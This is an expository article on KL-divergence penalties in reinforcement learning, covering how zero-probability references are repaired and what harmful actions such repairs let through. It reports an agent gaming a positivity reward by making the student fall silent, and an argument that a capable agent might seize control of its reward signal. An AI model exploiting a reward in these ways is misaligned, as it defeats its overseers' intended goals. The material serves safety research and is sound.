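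The evidence comes from the door task, where all the network-based references already had a floor of about 0.01. To separate the effect of the variance from that of the mean, the researchers gave every reference the same mean, which alone opened the door about 80% of the time. With variances from ordinary networks, ensembles or a related method, the trained agents succeeded at most 20% of the time, far less often than the mean alone, and eventually got worse. With a variance that rose away from the data, the agent succeeded nearly every time.

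This is strong evidence against a floor of 0.01, though the experiment didn't vary the floor. A much higher floor would weaken the pull in unfamiliar states, but it would do so equally in familiar states, where copying the experts is worthwhile.

### Gaussian-process references

The variance that worked came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the action in a new state from the recorded actions, giving more weight to those taken in similar states. Far from all the recordings, its prediction returns to a default with a large variance.

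Take a single recorded state. Suppose the variance is 1 before any data, the similarity of two states at distance d is exp(−d²/2), and the recorded action has a noise variance of 0.01. The variance at distance d is then

1 − exp(−d²)/1.01.

The reference's variance is 0.0099 at the recorded state, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 3. If an agent shifts its mean action by 0.5 from the reference's mean and keeps the same variance, its KL cost is 12.6 nats at the recorded state, 0.20 at distance 1 and 0.13 at distance 3. The KL cost therefore keeps the agent close to the expert's actions near recorded states and constrains it only weakly elsewhere. The designer still has to choose the similarity function, and Rudner and colleagues used different ones for the walking robots and the hand.

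With this reference, their agent learned faster than earlier methods on all three walking robots. It opened the door 90% of the time within 100,000 steps of practice, while the previous best method needed four times as many. On one of the robots, a single expert run of 1,000 steps worked as well as fifteen runs. Ensembles were competitive on that robot with fifteen runs but fell behind with one, which suggests that calibrated uncertainty matters most when data are scarce. The main drawback is computing time. A round of training that would otherwise take 12 seconds took 16 with 1,000 recorded steps and 47 with 15,000.

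Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, built a network that approximates this behaviour by passing its last layer through periodic functions. Their method infers a reward from the log-ratio between the copied policy and a default. In an unfamiliar state the log-ratio should be zero, but an ordinary network's policy there typically drifts to the limits of the action range, which produces spurious rewards. On the simulated hand, their agents matched or surpassed plain copying. Their method has several other new parts, so the results don't show how much the better-calibrated reference contributed.

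### Noise in proportion to ignorance

Pseudo-counts and Gaussian processes both add more randomness where there are fewer data. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of this on robots that first copy demonstrations and then improve through practice. It proves that plain copying can omit an action that the demonstrator sometimes takes and that good performance requires. Practising with the copy can't fix this, because the robot never tries the action. Averaging the copy with Laplace's rule, applied state by state, restores every such action and performs as well as plain copying up to a constant factor. The added randomness does little harm where data are scarce, because the copy may be wrong there anyway.

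One method for continuous actions trains an ensemble on resampled demonstrations and adds noise where its members disagree. The table gives success rates on 16 simulated kitchen tasks. After 2,000 practice runs, the robot samples several actions at each step and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

| Policy | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copy | 22.2% | 36.3% |
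| Copy with the same noise in every state | 20.9% | 47.6% |
| Copy with noise scaled to disagreement | 23.5% | 63.4% |

A real robot arm gave similar results, putting corn in a pot in 13 of 20 attempts instead of 5. In another simulated task, the gain came from having more actions to choose from after practice, and using the noisier policy only during practice made performance worse. These experiments don't test a KL cost directly, but the robot can only choose actions its policy sometimes samples, so the copied policy limits it much as a reference's support would.

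These methods estimate uncertainty about the demonstrator's behaviour, not about what an action would achieve. If the greenhouse log contained 10,000 leaks and the controller had waited through every one, a well-calibrated reference would assign nearly all its probability to waiting as the next step in a leak. Under Laplace's rule, the penalty for shutting the valve would be 9.21 nats, regardless of how much gas had escaped in those 10,000 leaks.

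## Floor probabilities and uniform mixtures as caps on cost

A designer can limit the KL cost of every action at once by mixing the reference with a uniform distribution. If there are |A| actions and the uniform distribution gets a share ε, the repaired reference is

p'(a) = (1−ε)·p(a) + ε/|A|.

The uniform mixture describes a controller that behaves as before with probability 1−ε and otherwise picks an action at random. Pseudo-counts give a mixture of the same form, but their ε shrinks as more data is logged, whereas here the designer fixes ε.

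### Two bounds

Neither term of the mixture is negative, so p'(a) is at least as large as each of them. The second term gives p'(a) ≥ ε/|A|, and therefore

−log p'(a) ≤ log(|A|/ε).

No action's price can exceed this cap. No policy's KL cost can exceed it either, because log(u(a)/p'(a)) is never more than −log p'(a).

The first term gives p'(a) ≥ (1−ε)·p(a), so replacing p with p' raises each log-ratio by at most log(1/(1−ε)). Averaging under u gives

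KL(u‖p') ≤ KL(u‖p) + log(1/(1−ε)).

With five actions and ε = 0.01, the cap is log 500, or 6.21 nats, and no policy's cost rises by more than 0.01 nats. The table gives the KL costs after the greenhouse's logged reference is mixed with the uniform distribution.

| Action | ε = 0 | ε = 0.00001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 1.61 |
| Open a vent | 3.51 | 3.51 | 3.45 | 3.06 | 1.61 |
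| Call the gardener | 9.21 | 9.19 | 6.17 | 3.91 | 1.61 |
| Shut the gas valve | ∞ | 13.1 | 6.21 | 3.91 | 1.61 |
| Disable the alarm | ∞ | 13.1 | 6.21 | 3.91 | 1.61 |

At ε = 0.01, the earlier controller's record on rare actions hardly affects their KL costs. It called the gardener once in 10,000 steps and never shut the valve, but the KL costs of the two actions differ by only 0.05 nats, because the uniform share supplies 0.0020 of the 0.0021 probability of calling. A mixture preserves differences in KL cost between actions whose reference probabilities are well above ε/|A| and nearly erases them below that level. A much smaller ε preserves the difference between calling and shutting the valve, but makes the KL cost of shutting the valve high again. At ε = 0.00001, with λ = 1 and a benefit of 10 units, the agent would shut it in only 4% of the steps during a leak, compared with 98% at ε =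 0.01.

The same repair works for the no-op reference. With ε = 0.01, waiting has probability 0.992 and a KL cost of 0.008 nats, while each of the other four actions, helpful or harmful, has a KL cost of 6.21 nats.

A hard floor gives similar costs. The designer raises every probability below some f to f, then divides all the probabilities by their new total. With f = 0.002, the total is 1.0059. Opening a vent then costs log(1.0059/0.0299), or 3.52 nats, and calling the gardener, shutting the valve and disabling the alarm each cost 6.22. The floor removes all difference in cost between rare and unprecedented actions but leaves the odds between waiting and opening a vent unchanged. The division also pushes the lowest probabilities slightly below f, so the cap is a little higher than log(1/f). To keep every probability at or above f, the designer can instead take the added probability only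 from actions above the floor, and repeat if one of those drops below it.

### Choosing ε and λ together

Solving the cap for ε gives

ε = |A|·exp(−C)

for a cap of C nats. In the greenhouse, a cap of 10 nats needs ε = 0.0002, a cap of 5 needs 0.034 and a cap of 3 needs 0.25. No uniform mixture can bring the cap below log |A|, here 1.61 nats, where the reference has become entirely uniform. Precision isn't very important, since a tenfold error in ε moves the cap by only 2.30 nats. A low cap does have a safety cost, because, as *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues, an optimiser can exploit whatever the reference fails to exclude.

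In units of reward, the KL cost is at most λ·log(|A|/ε). A designer who knows how much an action is worth can use that value to choose ε. Suppose shutting the valve in a leak is worth 10 units more than any other action. For the agent to shut it half the time, its reference probability has to be 1/(1 + exp(10/λ)). At λ = 1, this requires ε = 0.0002, and raising the frequency to 99% requires ε = 0.022. At λ = 5, shutting the valve even half the time requires ε = 0.60, which makes the reference mostly uniform.

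Different pairs of λ and ε can produce the same penalty for shutting the valve but affect the other actions very differently. In each row below, shutting the valve or disabling the alarm incurs a penalty of 6.21 units of reward.

| λ | ε | Wait | Open a vent | Call the gardener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 1.75 | 4.59 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 3.45 | 6.17 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 5.38 | 6.21 |

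A small λ with a tiny ε keeps most of the log's information about normal behaviour, whereas a large λ with a large ε turns the KL cost into a nearly constant penalty for not waiting. At λ = 5 no ε would work, because even under a uniform reference each action would have a KL cost of 8.05 units.

The cap also limits how much reward the agent can lose because of the KL cost. The agent could always follow the policy that would be best without a KL cost, and would then incur a KL cost of at most λ·log(|A|/ε) per step. Its chosen policy does at least as well in reward minus cost, and the cost is never negative, so its reward falls short of the best by at most this amount. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (Roger, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, with the smallest reference probability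 in place of ε/|A|.

For the greenhouse at λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the shortfall is guaranteed to be at most 6.21 units per step, which is a weak guarantee. A bound of 0.5 units would require lowering λ to 0.08 at the same ε. Changing ε alone would not be enough, because the cap cannot go below 1.61 nats and λ would still be 1.

### How the list of actions changes the cap

The cap grows with the number of actions because the uniform share is split among all of them. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ε = 0.01, the cap is 15.4 nats per token, compared with 10.8 for a purely uniform reference.

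The KL cost also depends on how finely the designer divides the actions. Suppose the valve can close at 100 different speeds and the designer lists each speed as a separate action. There are now 104 actions, and the cost of disabling the alarm rises from 6.21 nats to 9.25, although nothing about the alarm has changed. Shutting the valve at one particular speed also costs 9.25 nats. But if the agent picks the speed at random, shutting the valve costs only 4.64 nats, because the 100 speeds together receive almost all of the uniform share.

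Dividing an action over time raises the cap on its total KL cost. If the motor closes the valve in 40 small turns that the earlier controller never made, and the mixture applies at each step, the KL cost of closing the valve can reach 40 × 6.21 ≈ 249 nats. A designer can therefore guarantee a cap only for a particular list of actions and a particular time step.

A continuous action has no finite list of possible values. Suppose the old reference always sets the heater to 18 degrees, and the designer mixes in a uniform distribution between 15 and 25 with weight ε = 0.01. An agent that picks uniformly from a window w degrees wide, within that range but excluding 18, then has a KL divergence of log(10/(0.01·w)) nats from the new reference.

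| Width of the agent's window | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 4.6 |
| 1 degree | 6.9 |
| 0.1 degrees | 9.2 |
| 0.001 degrees | 13.8 |
| Exactly 20 degrees every time | ∞ |

A uniform mixture thus limits the cost of policies with bounded density, but a deterministic policy may still have an infinite cost. Rounding settings to the nearest tenth of a degree restores a finite cap of 9.22 nats, and rounding to the nearest hundredth raises it to 11.5. *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (2024) has a related restriction. It mixes a learned distribution with a uniform one to give it support everywhere, but its guarantee on log-loss (the average of −log of the probability given to the data) assumes densities that are bounded above and below on their support.

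### Mixing in a chosen list

The added distribution need not be uniform. Under (1−ε)p + εq, where q is any distribution, the KL cost of action a is at most log(1/(ε·q(a))). If q is uniform over k chosen actions, the cap for those actions is log(k/ε), however many other actions exist. The table compares several ways to allocate 1% of the probability and includes the hard floor for reference.

| Repair | Open a vent | Call the gardener | Shut the valve | Disable the alarm |
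|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mixture | 3.45 | 6.17 | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| Hard floor of 0.002, renormalised | 3.52 | 6.22 | 6.22 | 6.22 |
| Split between calling and the valve | 3.52 | 5.28 | 5.30 | ∞ |
| All on the valve | 3.52 | 9.22 | 4.61 | ∞ |

The chosen list lowers the KL cost of the useful action and leaves the harmful one impossible. If the designer wants, it can also keep the KL cost of calling the gardener well above that of the valve. But somebody has to know which actions belong on the list. A uniform mixture or a probability floor needs no judgement about individual actions, but it still needs a list of them. Chen and colleagues assume a fixed set of available actions in each state, so their positive minimum probability doesn't help with an action that the designer never listed.

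### Mixing in the agent's own policy

Another option is to mix the reference with whatever the agent is doing. The cost becomes

KL( u ‖ (1−α)p + αu ),

which is called a skew divergence. The mixture is at least α·u(a) for every action, so no log-ratio exceeds log(1/α). With α = 0.01 the cap is 4.61 nats, whether there are five actions or 50,000. It holds for continuous actions as well. An agent that always sets the heater to exactly 20 degrees, which the old reference never chose, pays 4.61 nats where a uniform mixture would charge an infinite amount. *α-Geodesical Skew Divergence* (2021) describes the skew divergence as an approximation to KL that doesn't require absolute continuity.

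The idea comes from a problem with zeros in language data. In *Measures of Distributional Similarity*, Lee wanted to estimate how likely a noun and verb were to occur together, when they never had in the training text, by looking at nouns that occur with similar verbs. The KL divergence between two nouns' verb distributions is undefined if one noun occurs with a verb that the other never does, so Lee mixed 1% of one distribution into the other.

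The test used the 1,000 most frequent nouns in a year of newswire. Given a noun and two verbs, the method had to pick the verb that occurred with the noun in held-out text. The skew divergence did better than all seven other measures, with an average error rate 4% lower than that of the previous best. *Quantum Skew Divergence* (2013) traces the skew divergence to an earlier version with equal weights. Lin introduced that version, which is capped at log 2, mainly because KL lacked good upper bounds.

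As a cost on behaviour, the skew divergence improves on the uniform mixture because it never exceeds the ordinary KL cost. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (Moeini, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is at most the smaller of log(1/α) and (1−α)·KL(u‖p). The paper uses the divergence to limit the training loss on each token when one language model learns from another.

It also changes which new actions the agent takes. Suppose the agent shuts the valve with probability δ and otherwise keeps the logged reference's proportions. Its cost is

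δ·log(1/α) + (1−δ)·log( (1−δ)/(1−αδ) ).

For very small δ and α = 0.01, this is about 3.62·δ. The agent pays at least 3.62 nats for every use of the valve, however rarely it uses it. Against a fixed reference with a positive probability of shutting the valve, the optimal policy always includes some use of it. Under the skew divergence, the agent never shuts the valve unless the benefit exceeds 3.62λ. At λ = 1, with every other action worth nothing:

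| Benefit of shutting the valve | Uniform mixture, ε = 0.01 | Skew divergence, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 75% |
| 10 | 98% | 99.8% |

The zero in the first row depends on the action's value, unlike the zeros in the original reference. If disabling the alarm were mistakenly valued at 5 units, the agent would disable it 75% of the time.

A cap on the cost also makes it less informative near the cap. An agent that always shuts the valve, one that always disables the alarm and one that alternates at random all have a cost of exactly 4.61 nats. *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (2026) describes this as saturation. It compares each policy in a population with a mixture of all of them, and proves that the divergence is at most the negative log of the policy's weight, or log M for M equally weighted policies. It warns that this limit can make the policies harder to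 tell apart.

The skew divergence has no fixed reference, so the simple formula for the optimal policy no longer applies. *CARE-RFT* (2026), which fine-tunes language models with a skewed penalty, defines the optimal change to each token's probability as the solution of an equation, subject to normalisation. It finds that the penalty is bounded for raising a token's probability but effectively unbounded for removing a token that is likely under the reference. In the greenhouse, too, the marginal cost of more frequent valve closures rises without limit as δ approaches 1, although the total stays below 4.61 nats.

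### Mixing at each step or once per episode

These caps all apply to a single step. With a uniform mixture at each of 100 steps, an agent that shuts the valve every time accumulates up to 100 × 6.21 = 621 nats. The reference draws again at each step, so a valve closure at step 50 is as surprising as one at step 1.

An episode-level mixture selects one policy at the start of each episode and uses it throughout. Suppose the reference selects the old controller with probability 0.99 and a new policy with probability 0.01. The probability of any whole episode is then at least 0.01 times its probability under the new policy. If an agent follows the new policy, its KL divergence from the reference over the episode is therefore at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, regardless of the episode's length. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* uses this argument to bound the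 total error of a predictor that averages over many possible sources of data. If the true source has weight w, the KL divergences at all steps add up to at most log(1/w).

The chain rule shows where the savings come from. At each step, the mixture's prediction depends on how likely each policy is given the actions so far, and Bayes' rule gives the new policy a weight of

w·u(h) / ( w·u(h) + (1−w)·p(h) )

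after a history h, where u(h) and p(h) are the probabilities of that history under the new policy and the old controller. If the new policy always opens a vent, which the old controller does with probability 0.0299, the weight rises quickly:

| Step | Probability of opening a vent under the mixture | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 3.23 |
| 2 | 0.275 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 0.921 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
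| 5 to 100 | above 0.999 | less than 0.001 in total |

A policy that always shuts the valve reaches the limit even faster. The old controller never shuts it, so the first closure adds 4.6 nats of KL divergence and proves that the new policy is in control, after which the other 99 closures add nothing.

The episode-level mixture solves the problem of habits with small benefits at each step. For example, an agent that gains 0.5 units each time it opens a vent seldom did so under a step-by-step KL cost at λ = 1. With the mixture, opening the vent at all 100 steps gains 50 units for a total KL cost of 4.6, so the agent almost always does it.

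The episode-level mixture also adds less cost to routine behaviour. With ε = 0.01, it adds at most 0.01 nats in total, while a step-level mixture can add 0.01 nats at every step, or 1 nat over 100 steps and 100 nats over 10,000. If step-level mixing is needed, shrinking ε over time reduces this accumulation. *Generalized Probability Smoothing* (2017) uses a uniform share of 1/(t+1) at step t, which limits the total added cost to log(T+1) over T steps, or 9.2 nats over 10,000. However, the cap rises to log(|A|·(t+1)), so an action first needed late in the run costs more.

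Moeini and colleagues see the vanishing penalty as a reason not to mix at the level of whole texts. Once the text so far clearly favours one component of the mixture, the divergence at later tokens goes to zero, and so does the training signal. They keep the mixing weight fixed at each token, so each position has its own limit. For an agent, the same effect means that after one deviation, a long series of further deviations can go unpenalised if they follow the new policy.

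The 4.6-nat limit applies only to an agent that follows one of the policies in the mixture. If the new policy shuts the valve at every step, an agent that waits once and then shuts the valve does something that neither policy ever does, so its KL cost is infinite. A more useful component would be "shut the valve if there is a leak, and otherwise act as the old controller does". Its weight stays at 0.01 until a leak occurs, and the agent can then respond at a KL cost of 4.6 nats.

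If the designer doesn't know which policy is right, they can split the 1% equally among a thousand candidates, which raises the limit to 11.5 nats. Giving the 1% to a policy that picks every action at random covers all possible behaviour, but the KL cost of shutting the valve at all 100 steps is then 166 nats.

A reference can also combine step-level and episode-level mixing. If it runs the leak policy in 1% of episodes and the old controller, itself a step-level uniform mixture, in the rest, then following the leak policy has a KL cost of at most 4.6 nats per episode. Any other behaviour has a cost of at most 6.21 nats per step plus 0.01 nats per episode, so no behaviour has an infinite cost.

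An episode-level reference needs memory because its probabilities depend on the history as well as the current state. *Model-Free Trajectory-based Policy Optimization with Monotonic Improvement* (2016) uses a mixture of this kind for a different purpose, reusing old samples to estimate which states the learner visits. The mixture draws one of the learner's earlier policies, with older ones less likely, and runs it for a whole episode. Keeping only the average action frequencies in each state would lose the limit on the episode's cost, because the average doesn't record which policy was chosen.

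A neural network trained on episodes from the mixture may lose it as well. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor whose KL divergence from the ideal mixture is at most η bits. For a component of weight w, they bound the total cost by

(e/(e−1))·( log₂(1/w) + η/w ) bits.

For w = 0.01, an η of 0.01 bits raises the guarantee from 4.6 nats to 8.4, and an η of 0.1 bits raises it to 18. The lower bound shows that a penalty of order η/w can occur. The construction uses an opening that is rare under the mixture but certain under one component, and a predictor that guesses uniformly for many steps after it. This barely affects the average loss, because the mixture seldom produces that opening.

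The extra prediction error is only of order η when averaged over components in proportion to their weights. But a designer who adds a rare policy to the reference cares about that policy, not the average. A low average training loss is therefore poor evidence that the new policy will have a low KL cost, and the designer should measure that cost directly.

### A floor on the agent's policy

A floor on the reference limits what the agent pays for an action but doesn't make the agent take it. Roger and colleagues also study a floor on the agent's own policy, which does. They require

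π(a) ≥ ε·p(a)

for every action, and show that the best policy under this constraint is ε·p + (1−ε)·π₀, where π₀ is the best policy without it. So the agent follows the reference at random in a share ε of its steps and does what it likes in the rest.

A floor of ε·p(a) on the agent's action probabilities has no effect where the reference probability p(a) is zero. If the reference never shuts the valve, the agent can also never shut it. Roger and colleagues assume a reference that gives every action positive probability, but the floor then applies to harmful actions too. With a uniform reference and ε = 0.01, the agent has to disable the alarm in at least 0.2% of its steps, whatever it knows about the consequences. If disabling it does 1,000 units of damage each time, the expected loss is at least 2 units per step. If the same floor of 0.002 is placed on the reference instead, with λ = 1,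 the agent disables the alarm with probability of about 0.002·exp(−1000), which is effectively zero.

Roger and colleagues' bound on the resulting bias contains a term εR, where R is the largest difference in value between actions in the same state. Lowering λ doesn't reduce this term, but the loss can be small if R is small. *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* generates its outputs from the mixture, so it keeps the uniform share on the order of the smaller of its two error tolerances. *Online Learning with Ordered Experts (via Two-point Feedback)* (2026) adds a uniform share ξ to the learner's own choices, which increases its total loss over T rounds by at most ξT, or at most 1 when ξ = 1/T. A reference in a KL cost doesn't itself generate behaviour, so the designer can give it a larger uniform share without making the agent act randomly.

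Forcing random actions helps the agent learn. A KL cost with a full-support reference already keeps each action's probability above p(a)·exp(−R/λ), but this limit shrinks exponentially as R grows. If the agent mistakenly believes that shutting the valve would lose 20 units, then at λ = 1 and a reference probability of 0.002 it will shut the valve about four times in a trillion steps, too rarely to discover its mistake. A floor on the policy's action probabilities guarantees that the agent keeps trying every action regularly.

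Roger and colleagues tested such a floor, with ε = 0.05 and λ = 2, in a small world of two rooms joined by a corridor. The reference moved at random, except that they varied how often it tried to enter the corridor. A reference that favoured the doorway cut the time needed to sample every action in every state by up to a factor of five when only 5% of attempts to enter succeeded, but the same bias tripled that time when every attempt succeeded. Extra probability on an action therefore speeds up learning only if the agent would otherwise have too little experience of what that action leads to.

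## What a repaired reference lets through

Pseudo-counts, uniform mixtures and hard floors all give probability to unused actions regardless of what those actions do. They let the greenhouse agent shut the gas valve, but they also let it disable the alarm. Before the repair, the agent would never have disabled the alarm, however badly the reward function overvalued doing so.

A KL cost can rule out an outcome absolutely only if the reference gives that outcome zero probability, because a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as the KL weight λ falls, any advantage one policy has over another in measured reward eventually outweighs any difference in their KL divergence from the reference. At λ = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a common value for language models, a cap of 6.21 nats limits the penalty to about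 0.006 units of reward.

Other measures of departure from the reference may not prohibit anything. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest change the agent makes to the probability of any event. If a designer limits it to 0.05, the agent can disable the alarm in 5% of steps even if the reference never does. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the reference is exactly the policy the designer trusts. If the reward is wrong, those may be the actions the designer most wants to prevent.

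### Equal prices for the valve and the alarm

Under the repaired reference p', the odds between the two actions are

π(alarm)/π(valve) = ( p'(alarm)/p'(valve) )·exp( ( r(alarm) − r(valve) )/λ ).

A uniform mixture gives both actions the reference probability ε/|A|. The ratio of these probabilities is 1, so ε cancels and the odds depend only on the rewards and λ.

Suppose gas is leaking, λ = 1 and shutting the valve is worth 10 units. An error in the reward function makes disabling the alarm worth 11, and the other actions are worth nothing.

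| ε | Shut the valve | Disable the alarm | Other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.00001 | 3.8% | 10.3% | 85.9% |
| 0.0002 | 20.6% | 56.0% | 23.4% |
| 0.01 | 26.7% | 72.7% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | less than 0.01% |

For any positive ε, the agent is 2.72 times as likely to disable the alarm as to shut the valve. This ratio varies with λ, from 1.22 at λ = 5 to 7.39 at λ = 0.5, but no value of λ makes the agent more likely to shut the valve than to disable the alarm.

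Making the floor low enough to be safe against such errors defeats its purpose. If errors can make a harmful action look up to 10λ better than the alternatives, keeping the probability of that action below 1% requires a reference probability of at most about 0.00000045. With the same floor, the probability of shutting the valve would be only about 1% even when shutting it really is 10λ better than the alternatives.

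The objection depends on the reward being wrong. If the reward function correctly valued disabling the alarm at −10 units, then at ε = 0.01 the agent would shut the valve 98% of the time and disable the alarm about twice in a billion steps. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of an action's true value, and true value has no upper limit, then lowering λ makes the true value achieved by the optimal policy arbitrarily high. But they think the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

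When the reward favours bad answers, a KL cost with a full-support reference limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with noisy rewards and finds that the share of bad answers settles strictly between 0 and 1, approaching 1 as the weight on the KL cost goes to 0. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* presents full support as an advantage because it keeps every action available, but that includes harmful actions.

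### A close copy of a trusted policy

A reference is often a model of a person the designer trusts. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that staying close to such a model doesn't guarantee staying close to the person.

Let τ be the trusted policy, β the model of it and π the agent's policy. The paper proves that for any ε > 0, both KL(τ‖β) and KL(π‖β) can be at most ε while KL(π‖τ) is infinite. The proof takes two lines:

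1. Let τ never take some action, and let β take it with probability ε/2, or ½ if ε is above 1.
2. Let π equal β. Then KL(π‖β) = 0 and KL(τ‖β) = −log(1 − ε/2) ≤ ε for ε up to 1, but π takes an action that τ never takes.

Suppose the greenhouse owner never disables the alarm, but a smoothed model of the owner disables it in 0.5% of steps. The model is very good by the usual standard, since the owner's behaviour has a divergence of only 0.005 nats from it. An agent that copies the model has a KL cost of zero, and one that disables the alarm at every step has a cost of 5.30 nats per step. Both costs would be infinite if measured against the owner's real behaviour.

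The mismatch comes from the direction of the divergence. Training a model β on the owner's behaviour τ makes KL(τ‖β) small. This divergence penalises the model for missing things the owner does, but hardly penalises it for giving a little probability to things the owner never does. An agent with a faulty reward can exploit those things.

### Behaviour after an unprecedented event

The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal learner that uses Solomonoff induction. This method treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. The learner observes a trusted person's actions and then serves as the reference for an agent that maximises a reward.

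Suppose something happens for the first time, such as both heaters failing on the same day. By the theorem, the agent then has a policy with nearly the highest possible reward and a bounded total KL cost for the rest of its run. The bound depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event, the reward function and a number that specifies how close the policy comes to the maximum reward. It doesn't depend on the length of the run or on how the trusted person would have behaved.

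For any program that explains the person's behaviour so far, a slightly longer program behaves identically until both heaters fail and then maximises the reward. Both make the same predictions about everything observed, so the data do not change their relative weight. If the switch takes 100 extra bits, the longer programs keep at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the total weight. As with an episode-level mixture, the agent's total KL penalty for following them is at most log(2¹⁰⁰), or about 69 nats, however many steps remain.

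More training data helps only by making simple events harder to find. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One example of a simple event is reaching a time step with a very short description, such as a huge power of ten. The agent can also copy the reference until a suitable event occurs without using any of its KL budget, which leaves the whole budget for afterwards.

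The theorem is about an ideal that no computer can run, and it proves only that there is a high-reward policy with a small KL divergence from the reference. Whether that policy is harmful depends on the reward. The paper argues that near-maximal reward is often a bad sign, because a capable agent might get it by taking control of the reward signal.

### An experiment with a silent teacher

The paper also tests part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, while the original Mixtral model played the student and also served as the reference. Another model scored the positivity of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The episode ended after 256 tokens.

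A constant penalty per token was hard to tune. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. The researchers instead gave the agent a KL budget for the whole episode. They ran training three times with a budget of 20 nats and four times with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little.

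The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing, because an empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence leaves room for many replies in one episode. The original model rarely begins a conversation this way, so the first silences used much of the budget. After a few empty turns, the original model assigns more probability to further ones, so the agent could stay silent while using little more of the budget. The agent also used part of the budget once to switch from double to single line spacing, which fitted in still more replies. The 10-nat agents didn't have enough budget to change the spacing. They used almost all their budget on switching to silence, and only partly succeeded.

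Doubling the episode to 512 tokens with the same total budget left the share of empty teacher turns about the same at 10 nats and raised it at 20. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original model's transcripts better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

The experiment is good evidence that a small KL budget can permit a lasting change in behaviour, though it covers only one model and one reward. It is weaker evidence about distance from real teachers, which the researchers couldn't measure. They argue that a 10-nat change would be consistent with behaviour seen in one real conversation in 22,000 (e¹⁰ is about 22,000), and they doubt that repeated silence is even that common. They also acknowledge that silence is simple, but not because it maximises reward, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem's claim that near-optimal policies have short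 descriptions.

Later work on safety training supports the idea that most of the KL divergence can occur early in an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) analyses models whose training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer to a harmful request. Once the answer begins with a refusal, the model's tendency to continue consistently produces the rest. The same mechanism can therefore allow a desirable change with little KL divergence from the reference.

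Other lasting changes keep the model away from the reference throughout the answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) measures the KL divergence at each token and reports that its safety training keeps the divergence high throughout answers to safety prompts, but low on general ones. The total divergence from such a change grows with the length of the answer, as *Don't Peek at the Answer* proves for reasoning that departs from the reference at a constant fraction of tokens. A limit on the total therefore restrains behaviour that stays unlikely under the reference much more than behaviour that the reference will continue by itself.

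### Taking the lowest plausible probability

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes the opposite of smoothing. Its reference comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, who study a learner that imitates a person and can ask that person for help. The learner keeps several models of the person and works as follows:

1. Rank the models by their current weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
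2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
3. These probabilities usually sum to less than 1. Use what is left over as the probability of asking the person to choose.

Suppose three models of how the owner responds to a leak remain plausible, and none of them ever waits.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Equal average | Lowest | Price under average | Price under lowest |
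|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a vent | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.20 |
| Call the gardener | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.367 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Shut the gas valve | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.217 | 0.15 | 1.53 | 1.90 |
| Disable the alarm | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0 | 4.09 | ∞ |

Averaging over the models makes the alarm available even if only one doubtful model allows it, whereas taking the minimum rules the alarm out if any plausible model excludes it. The imitator asks the owner in the remaining 25% of cases.

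If the owner's true policy is among the remaining models, the lowest probability they assign to an action is never above the true one. Each log-ratio is then at least as large as it would be against the true policy, so an agent within 10 nats of this pessimistic reference is also within 10 nats of the true policy. Any action the owner never takes has an infinite cost. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy stays among the remaining models at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. If w is one in a million, setting α = 10⁻⁸ makes this probability at least 99%.

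The models may differ so much that no action is permitted. If one model assigns probability one to the owner opening a vent and another assigns probability one to the owner calling the gardener, the lowest probability across models is zero for every action, so every action has an infinite KL cost. The agent must then be able to decline to act and ask for help.

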